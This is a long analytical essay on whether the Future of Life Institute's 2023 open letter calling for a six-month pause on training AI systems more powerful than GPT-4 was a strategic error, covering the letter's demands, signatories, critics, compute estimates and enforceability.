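# Was the 2023 letter calling for a six-month AI pause a strategic error?

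## The letter and the people behind it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. In the letter, dated 22 March 2023, the signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No company paused, and people who share FLI's fears have argued ever since about whether the letter helped or damaged their cause. Much of that argument depends on exactly what FLI asked for, and of whom.

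### GPT-4 and the race of early 2023

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model that takes in text and images and produces text in reply. The public could use it through the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. In its announcement, excerpted in Willison (2023), OpenAI rated GPT-4 at human level on various professional and academic tests, but less capable than people in many real-world situations. Companies train such a model by having it predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each error, software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that later predictions are slightly better. The pause requested in the letter applied only to training, not to the use of models already trained. According to *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a Future of Life Institute paper for governments, training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running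 for months. Few companies could afford that. The companies that train the most capable models of their day are called frontier labs, and in early 2023 they were OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind.

These companies were moving quickly. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 less than four months later. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and built its technology into the search engine Bing. According to Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), Google had kept its own language models from the public on ethical grounds, but it now hurried out a rival chatbot, Bard. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing that "a race starts today", and describes a "Code Red" at Google, with a fast-track review for new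 releases. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) called the new model the latest salvo in an increasingly heated competition. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who signed the letter but was not personally worried about human extinction, told Wired that people had barely had time to explore the uses and misuses of ChatGPT before OpenAI upgraded it.

### What FLI asked for

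FLI began the letter by complaining about poor planning. It wrote that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then posed four questions. The first two were whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether we should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. A reader in 2023 could easily picture both. FLI went much further in the other two, asking whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". The footnotes have a similar range, from the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, a critique of large language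 models, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

FLI moved from the letter's questions to its demand by quoting OpenAI. The company had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." It thus presented its demand as a call for the labs to do now what OpenAI had said might eventually be important.

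The letter asks every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, and not to resume for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI did not explain how anyone would verify a halt, as Wired pointed out on 29 March. The version that Wired quoted that day also named "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was not training GPT-5, and the phrase does not appear in the final text.

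The letter also does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested a definition on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It said that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and the figure FLI used in April was an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch.

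During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols were supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this standard and cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles set a weaker test, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

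It is not entirely clear how long the pause was meant to last. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum, but also wrote that nobody should build powerful systems before there is well-founded confidence that their effects will be good and their risks manageable. Three weeks later, FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* described the request as a pause *until* the labs had protocols that would make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A six-month halt can end on a known date, whereas a halt until someone demonstrates safety might go on for years.

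Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on a list of governance measures:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
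- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

FLI conceded in its FAQ that none of this could be finished in six months. It hoped a pause would channel political will towards the longer-term work.

The request left out much of the AI industry. FLI wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. Research could continue, focused on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and companies could keep selling products already on the market. In the FAQ, FLI described its target as "a very small pool of actors". As precedents for stopping, the letter cited human cloning and the modification of inherited genes, and the FAQ cited early work on recombinant DNA, where scientists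 halted experiments and then agreed on rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California.

### The organisation and the signatures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on an effective altruism discussion site, lists five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran FLI at first. In January 2015 it brought together AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists at a conference in Puerto Rico, and that year it also started a grant programme for AI safety research. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for the field, which the pause letter cites. On the day the press took up the letter, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for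 Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) noted that Elon Musk had funded and advised FLI.

Open letters were a familiar tool for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its *FLI Open Letters* page lists more than a dozen, on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as well as AI. An earlier letter against autonomous weapons has 34,378 signatures, more than the page gives for the pause letter, so the number of signatures can hardly explain why the pause letter drew so much more attention.

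FLI's staff wrote the text. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits. According to the FAQ, everyone else learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students who surveyed early signatories for a course, report that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry and collected their signatures weeks before publication. The final wording can't have been ready many weeks before, since a footnote cites a 16 March interview with OpenAI's chief executive. The letter spread on social media before FLI's embargo ended, and some people added false names before FLI was ready to check them.

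Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Others included the economist Daron Acemoglu; the physicist John Hopfield, an inventor of an early type of neural network; and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which was building generative models. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers, but nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

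Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with its request. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The students acknowledge that the sample is small and skewed, though there is no obvious reason the skew would favour people who doubted the letter's central demand.

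Counts of the letter's signatories vary by source and date. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later, Akhil (2023) reported over 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. Yet the institute's figure in April was "over 20,000", and the copy of the letter it made on 5 May gives 27,565. Struckman and Kupiec, writing at about that time, give more than 50,000. The institute's page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026.

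Some of these figures probably count every name submitted, while others count only those that FLI had checked. The Brussels Times' *More than 12,000 signatories call for slowing down the development of AI* supports this, reporting about 50,000 signatures, of which FLI had authenticated about a quarter. The MIT figure would then be the raw total, and FLI's lower figures would be what remained at each stage of checking. FLI now verifies every signature it publishes by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each one. For most purposes 31,810 is the safer number, though neither figure shows how many signatories knew anything about AI.

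### From March to September 2023

The letter is dated 22 March, but the wide press coverage came on 29 March. At an online press conference with FLI representatives, Bengio warned that six months was "not going to be enough" and that the letter was only a beginning, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. That same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its framework for AI ethics. FLI published its FAQ on 31 March.

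On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which addressed governments instead of the labs. Most of its seven recommendations expand items from the letter's list. For instance, a company would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing power, and outside auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before their release. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liability would not require proof of negligence. FLI made these recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", and none of them requires a pause.

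The labs did not heed the letter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published in response the same day, admits that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". FLI thought the pace had, if anything, increased.

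The six months ran out on 22 September, and no lab had announced a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) listed other developments since March: a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House. In the same document, Marcus saw a lot of talk and many photo opportunities, but no new laws. Tegmark, who had led the effort as the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

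Critics of the letter, some of them in the AI safety community, say that FLI publicly showed its own weakness by asking for something no lab would grant. They say the wording and the false signatures invited ridicule, and that Musk's signature drew attention away from the warning and toward him. They also argue that GPT-4 was not dangerous enough to justify an emergency stop, and that if people remember this alarm as premature, the next one will be harder to raise. Defenders answer that the letter should not be judged by whether it led to a pause. In their view, it made it respectable for politicians and researchers to voice fear of advanced AI in public. They also say it prepared the way for the extinction statement, which the heads of the leading labs signed less than ten weeks after the date on the letter.

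## What it would mean for the letter to be a strategic error

If FLI never counted on a pause, the lack of one proves little against the letter. If it did count on one, the lack of one proves rather more, but still not that publishing the letter was a strategic error. Someone who makes that charge has to defend four premises:

1. FLI had an identifiable aim when it published the letter.
2. In March 2023 it could have taken some other, better course.
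3. The letter served FLI's aim worse than that course would have.
4. FLI could have foreseen this at the time.

A critic who gives up any of these claims is making a different charge. If a respected signatory had turned out in April to be a fraud, and the scandal had ruined the letter's chances, FLI would have been unlucky, but nobody could reasonably fault its judgement in March. A critic who can't name a better course is only saying that FLI asked for something and didn't get it. Failed requests are often worth making, since a one-in-fifty chance of success is worth taking if every other option has a one-in-a-hundred chance. And if the letter did at least as well as the alternatives would have, a critic might still call it reckless, but would have to admit that the risk didn't lead to a worse result.

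Whether the letter was a strategic error also has to be judged against FLI's own aim. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible may think the letter was harmful, but they disagree with FLI's goals. A critic who shares FLI's fears but expects a pause to make AI more dangerous is objecting to the policy the letter proposed.

Critics rarely spell all this out. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, argued that FLI had lost credibility with AI developers, whom it would need to achieve its aims. He accused it of "virtue signaling" and said, "It hurts the cause." Hoffman describes one way the letter may have harmed FLI's aims, but he doesn't compare the letter with anything else FLI might have done. He would also have to show that a politer approach would have kept the developers' goodwill, and that FLI could have used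 this goodwill to make development slower or safer. As a co-founder, he was well placed to know what developers thought of the letter, but he also had a stake in the answer.

### What FLI wanted

Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said that AI had advanced faster than many experts predicted, and that people who were anxious about it kept quiet for fear of being "branded Luddite scaremongers". He had hoped the letter would "legitimize" their worry. He thought it had done this extremely well, citing Senate hearings, politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject, and people far outside AI who objected to "tech bros" deciding the future.

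Tegmark had an obvious reason to remember it this way. Six months had passed without a pause, and an organiser who has missed one goal may well come to believe that he had a different one. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, now thought that the UK government's coming summit on AI safety was the best bet for "slowing down" AI development, which Axios called a "subtle reframing" of the original goal. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, had reported Musk's own doubts in June. But Musk did not write the letter, so his expectations are poor evidence of what FLI wanted.

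The wording of the letter is better evidence, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose it before anyone knew the result. FLI called for an immediate pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback. It noted that society had paused other technologies and added, "We can do so here." It wrote nothing about making a conversation respectable. Someone reading only the letter would conclude that FLI wanted a pause and thought one was possible. But few organisers would say in a petition that they expected it to fail, so the wording is weak evidence of what FLI privately expected.

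The Future of Life Institute was more open about having several aims in its FAQ, which it posted two days after the letter made headlines. Its "central hope" was that the racing companies would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. FLI believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure from their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. But it also wrote that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern", and that the proposal could help create the political will for slower reforms. The remark about an undercurrent is very close to what Tegmark said in September, so he did not invent this aim after the fact, though FLI gave the pause more prominence in March.

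Tegmark's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that spring suggests that raising public concern was partly a means to a pause. According to *The case for halting AI development*, a listener's summary on the EA Forum, Tegmark did not think safety research was keeping up with AI development, and saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes. He also believed that enough public pressure could slow the race. He still seemed to hold this view of public pressure in September, when he told Albergotti that politicians who listened to their voters would set safety standards, and that these would "cause there to be a pause".

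Tegmark is probably right, then, that he did not expect the labs to stop at once, but his account is simpler than the record. FLI wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down, and it wanted the public and politicians to take up the question, partly because they might bring about a slowdown. So the lack of a pause by September 2023 doesn't settle whether the letter served its purpose. Evidence that the letter made a later slowdown less likely would count heavily against it, whichever of FLI's statements one believes.

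FLI can't credit every later benefit to its own good judgement, either. Tegmark said that the letter's success had "overwhelmed" him. FLI's newsletter a year after publication included a post in which the institute wrote that "far more" had happened "than we could have predicted". If the benefits were much larger than FLI foresaw, some of them were good luck, just as a harm nobody could have foreseen would have been bad luck.

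### What the early signatories expected

Tegmark was looking back after six months, whereas Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories much sooner why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public. They then emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected messages from their own MIT addresses to get through. They asked each person for a 30-minute interview and offered two online forms to those with less time. The 21 interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

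Like nearly all the others, Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, was doubtful about a pause, and he did not believe that any signatory expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. But some did want a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel, a software researcher, did not think that anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4.

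The signatories had three audiences in mind: AI developers, regulators and the public. Many signatories sympathised with the developers and blamed competition for the race. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust each other to stop. Reiner believed the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He even thought companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Perilli doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AI that rivals humans at almost any task) would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way.

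Others put more hope in governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Perilli saw the letter as the only way to attract so much attention from the media and regulators. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, was less hopeful because he thought governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue.

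All the interviewees seem to have hoped that the letter would improve public understanding of AI. Despite his objections, Baeza-Yates saw that its famous signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". Joe Kwon, who researches ways to make models behave as expected, would have been happy with public attention and proposals for regulation even if the moratorium failed.

The study has serious limits. Only about a quarter of the people the students emailed contributed, and the students deliberately sought out people from MIT. They heard from no experts who had refused to sign, some of whom may have refused because they thought the letter a mistake. The paper was not peer reviewed, although the interviewees read and approved what it said about them. By the dates the students give, they held nearly all the interviews in late April and early May, when the letter was already famous and no lab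 had paused, so signatories may have adjusted their memories, as Tegmark may have. But they had less reason than he did to protect the letter's reputation, and several were willing to criticise it.

These people did not write the letter, so their hopes don't establish what FLI hoped for. Their answers are more useful for judging what FLI could have foreseen. If almost none of them expected a pause, FLI could hardly have been surprised when the labs carried on. This helps critics who think FLI wanted an immediate halt, because it suggests the failure was foreseeable. It also helps defenders who think FLI wanted public attention, because at least some signatories foresaw that the letter would attract it.

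### Bad policy and bad strategy

Whether a pause is good policy is a separate question from whether it was wise to ask for one. Baeza-Yates signed the letter although he thought its request was wrong. Moshe Vardi may have done the same. He disagreed with nearly all of the letter but valued it as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Someone could also want a pause but think that demanding it publicly in March 2023 made it less likely.

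AI safety researchers do not always keep these questions apart. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Three thought that advocating a pause was bad, and one was in favour of a pause. The subject did not come up with the other 13, so their views on it are unknown.

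McLean chose his interviewees partly for their variety and seniority, and partly because he could reach them. All were at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's future. None came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential AI safety organisation whose executive director had signed the pause letter. The count might have been closer if he had included MIRI. The three-to-one margin is too small, and the sample too informal, to show what the field thought.

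The reasons McLean reports come from one of the three, Nora Belrose, who had written an essay against pausing. She expects a pause to worsen alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. She also thinks that during a pause some work on more capable systems would move underground, where regulation is looser, and that lifting the pause would make a very sudden jump in capabilities more likely.

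All three are predictions about what a pause would do. No pause happened, so the letter cannot have caused these harms. If Belrose is right, FLI asked for a bad policy and was lucky that the labs ignored it. To call the letter a strategic error on these grounds, a critic would have to argue that FLI's deepest aim was to make AI safer, that a pause would have made it more dangerous, and that FLI should have known this in March 2023. That argument is possible, but it depends entirely on the dispute about policy, and it would be even stronger against a letter that had persuaded every lab to stop. A fair test of FLI's strategy is whether the letter helped to slow development, taking that goal as given.

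Other answers in McLean come closer to that test, though they support different conclusions. Four experts thought that some people in AI safety put others off with extreme or strange views. McLean's examples include the protest group PauseAI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but not the pause letter. Three experts complained that the movement had long underestimated what it could gain by winning over the public and getting policies passed. If they are right, the older mistake was avoiding public campaigning, and the letter was a step towards correcting it.

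### What else FLI could have done

FLI had at least five alternatives to the letter in March 2023: it could have stayed silent, lobbied privately, made a narrower request, stated the risk without requesting anything, or made a stronger demand.

If FLI had stayed silent, it would have lost no credibility. The anxious people Tegmark described might have kept quiet for longer, or someone else might have spoken up. Some of the attention that followed the letter would probably have come anyway. Jamie Bernardi, one of McLean's interviewees, credited ChatGPT with pushing AI into the mainstream and setting off policymakers' rush of interest. The letter's defenders therefore can't attribute everything that happened after March 2023 to it.

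Private lobbying would have meant persuading lab leaders and officials without a public campaign. FLI was already doing some of this. It had supported the EU's AI law, and Tegmark talked to leaders of AI companies. The useful comparison is therefore between lobbying alone and lobbying backed by a famous letter, and it depends on whether the letter increased or reduced FLI's access to lab leaders and officials. Tegmark had little faith in lobbying alone. According to *The case for halting AI development*, he thought the largest technology companies' lobbyists had more control over policy than policymakers had over the companies, and he cited individual companies' efforts to have their models excluded from the EU law.

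FLI could have made a narrower request. It could have asked every lab to commit to the OpenAI suggestions it had quoted, which were independent review before training and limits on the growth of computing power. It could have proposed a conditional pause, in which labs would commit to stop if a stated danger sign appeared. Or it could have taken a specific complaint to a regulator, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy did that same week.

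In July 2026, employees of frontier labs made a more limited request in a letter about being able to "pace" AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises them for separating groundwork for a future intervention from a call to intervene immediately, and for avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown". FLI could have used similar wording in 2023, but lab employees might not have signed then, since by 2026 they had seen three more years of AI progress.

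Asking for less also carries a risk. If everyone who wants a halt asks only for a milder measure, such as an audit, politicians may reasonably conclude that nobody wants a halt. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and signed the pause letter, criticised this habit in an essay with a co-author, Gabe. They had met too many people who wanted AI progress to stop but asked only for what seemed feasible. These people worried about the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support in public without seeming extreme, and expected a bolder proposal to make others take them less seriously.

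FLI could also have described the danger without proposing a remedy, as CAIS did two months later in its extinction statement. People who disagree about what to do can all sign a bare statement of risk, but it gives governments and companies nothing specific to accept or refuse. Struckman and Kupiec credited FLI's concrete proposal with bringing together some of the field's strongest minds and starting hundreds of conversations.

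Finally, FLI could have demanded more, such as a halt with no end date. In TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter. He did not sign because he thought FLI was understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it". His essay appeared on the day the letter made headlines, so some readers saw FLI's request alongside a more radical one. That may have made FLI look moderate or made the whole subject look extreme.

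## The charge that a six-month pause was unrealistic

These alternatives all look better if FLI's request had no chance of being met. Critics called the pause unrealistic from the first day, but they meant at least four things: that the labs would never agree, that nobody could verify or enforce a halt, that six months was too short to write the safety protocols FLI wanted, and that governments could not act in time. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The difficulty of a pause also depends on how much companies would have had to give up, which is easier to estimate now than in March 2023.

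### What the companies would have had to stop

FLI suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it. Researchers count this in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ of these operations to train GPT-4. If that were the limit, the models most likely to have been affected are three that companies announced in November and December 2023.

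| Model | Company | Estimated operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |

Epoch AI does not say when the companies trained them. But *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Companies also usually test a model before they announce it, so some of this training probably took place between 22 March and 22 September.

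Google would have had the most to stop. It said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest Gemini model used more than twice GPT-4's computation. The estimate is based partly on the model's scores on standard tests, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the true figure is 2.2 times lower, it would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, still slightly above GPT-4's total. On Epoch's estimate, Google could have completed about 42% of the run before reaching that limit. It would then have had to wait or use its chips for something smaller.

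It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to stop anything, because GPT-4 Turbo is 5% over the limit, well within the estimate's margin of error. Inflection, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman was one of the letter's harshest critics, could have trained Inflection-2 without breaking the pause. The first Anthropic and Meta models on Epoch AI's list date from 2024, and Anthropic's, Claude 3 Opus, also falls below GPT-4. So the pause would probably have restricted Google, possibly OpenAI, and nobody else on the list. However, the list covers only disclosed models, and labs may have run large experiments that they never announced.

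Much larger models were still some way off. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4, was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

These figures fit a prediction from the week of the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares FLI's fears, argued in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that a six-month pause would have "very little impact on the pace of progress". He argued that the labs could still collect data, refine GPT-4 and connect it to other software, and that OpenAI would later train GPT-5 using methods that had improved for another six months. He wrote that anyone who thought the pause would do terrible damage to progress was either lying or had misunderstood the proposal or the industry, unless he had misunderstood them himself.

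The figures also count against an objection that several people in AI safety raised at the time, which was that the pause would mainly make OpenAI lose its lead. They thought a clear leader was safer than a close race, because a company that is well ahead can slow down when its models become dangerous without being overtaken. If OpenAI stood still for six months while others caught up, it could no longer do that. Some also trusted OpenAI more than Meta or the Chinese companies, since it at least acknowledged the danger and had a plan for safety research.

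Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was ahead where it mattered, and thought that a lead which six months could erase wasn't worth much. He also pointed out that the argument assumes OpenAI would eventually give up its lead. Senate testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon provided a simpler answer. He said on 16 May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin in the next six months, a period that ran to mid-November, well after a six-month pause would have ended. By Altman's account, OpenAI could have accepted the pause without delaying GPT-5. Google, which the objectors thought was behind, would have had to interrupt a training run.

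### Whether the labs would have agreed

Altman did not take this easy opportunity. Speaking by video to an MIT audience on 13 April, he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He complained that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (Musto, 2023). Musto also quotes him as saying that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He also thought FLI had overlooked the more pressing problem. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he said OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues", which the letter had "totally left out".

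Altman had an interest in making the letter look uninformed, but FLI made it easy for him. Besides making the mistake about GPT-5, FLI had asked for a pause only on training, which would have allowed most of OpenAI's next steps. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, shared the worry about add-ons. He thought that if GPT-4 was dangerous at all, the danger would come from combining it with plug-ins, which OpenAI introduced less than two weeks after releasing the model. But he saw no way to restrict them, because anyone with access to a model can write software around it.

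Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, did not sign either. He later said that a pause by the signatories alone would be useless because the whole world, including China, would have to pause, and he asked who would have monitored it. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

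The critics were right that the labs would refuse, but it is less clear that no approach could have worked. Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could train something beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and few industries would be as easy to bring together for talks. He thought it odd to call coordination impossible when OpenAI had said the labs would soon need more of it. Hassabis also saw some hope in the fact that the race had only a few leaders, who all knew each other.

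That makes it harder to excuse FLI for launching the letter without any of those leaders. Some early critics complained that FLI had not brought in the labs whose consent it needed. Mowshowitz listed failure to get the right signatures among the bad reasons for opposing the letter. He was right for someone deciding whether to sign, but FLI's plan depended on the labs agreeing. He had a better reply to people who wanted FLI to consult the effective altruism community before going public. He argued that two more months was too long a delay when AI was moving so fast, and that opponents would have got hold of the draft and attacked it before anyone important had signed. This is a good reason not to circulate a draft on internet forums, but a much weaker reason not to show one to three or four chief executives, and Tegmark was already in touch with leaders of AI companies. The executives would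 probably still have said no, but FLI might at least have learned that GPT-5 was not in training and which commitments the companies were willing to discuss.

### Verifying and enforcing a halt

Even if every lab had agreed to pause, each would have needed a way to check that the others were complying, and FLI had not proposed one. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that the US government would struggle to enforce a pause. Officials would have no easy way even to list the companies and universities that the rule covered. They lacked the staff and equipment to check compliance, so they would probably have to ask each organisation to certify its own. Unless someone inside reported a violation, it would be "nearly impossible to detect". Unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to obtain and have few uses, data and computing power are easy to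 obtain and have endless legitimate uses.

The last point is true of computing in general but doubtful for training runs the size of GPT-4's, which use thousands of specialised chips. Mowshowitz thought training was the best place to apply a limit because it was slow and expensive and required controlled equipment and rare expertise, while a small rogue group could do almost everything that happens to a model afterwards. Altman made a similar argument for international AI standards. He told senators that such standards sounded impractical but were workable, because so few advanced chips were available and the United States had power over the companies involved.

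Brookings had a stronger case about monitoring what happens inside a data centre. An inspector who finds ten thousand chips in use still has to establish whether they are training one forbidden model or several permitted ones. A company could also split its work, change its methods to get more from less computation, or stop just below the limit. FLI had no answer to this in March 2023, and Brookings noted that an answer would first need a definition of size and someone to measure it. Public promises and the risk of a leak might have been enough for a voluntary pause among four companies, since thousands of employees would have known about the promise, but they would not have been enough for a law covering a whole country.

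A limit fixed at GPT-4's level would also have become harder to enforce over time. Lee estimates that by December 2025, Microsoft's largest data centre could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. A run that had once occupied a huge cluster for three months would have been a small part of one site's workload. This is a serious objection to a long pause at a fixed threshold, but it hardly matters for a pause that ends in September 2023.

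The most common form of the enforcement objection concerned China. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes the technology investor Daniel Petre asking, "Do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually sides with large technology companies, argued that the United States should speed up because China could race ahead. Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, told TUM (2023) that nobody could enforce such a moratorium globally.

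Petre was probably right about China's intentions, but a six-month pause would not have given China the lead. Epoch AI's list includes four Chinese models. The earliest, GLM-4, came out in January 2024, and its developer used a little over half as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4. American companies could have paused for six months in 2023 and still had the largest models by computation, though with a smaller margin. The objection is much stronger against a pause lasting years, and FLI had not said when the pause would end.

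### Six months, or until the systems are safe

Gasser also thought six months was too short to put the letter's proposed rules in place. FLI and its defenders could reply that the letter calls for a pause of "at least" six months. The letter would therefore not contradict itself even if nobody could write and audit safety protocols by September.

This answer creates a new problem, because the protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Several people in AI safety refused to sign because of that phrase, since they did not believe any audit could prove this about a future model. One of them imagined the labs announcing after six months that they had protocols that met the standard. If he had signed the letter and then objected that no such protocols existed, the labs could fairly have asked why he had called for them.

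The burden of proof was Mowshowitz's "biggest worry" too. He doubted that the developers of any technology with wide social effects could show in advance that those effects would be positive, as FLI required. The requirement came close to a ban, though FLI was unwilling to call it one. He would have asked developers to show that they could contain a new system and that it posed no existential risk, and to publish a risk assessment before releasing it. That is also a high standard, but engineers can at least test for particular dangers, while nobody can test whether a general-purpose technology will be good for the world.

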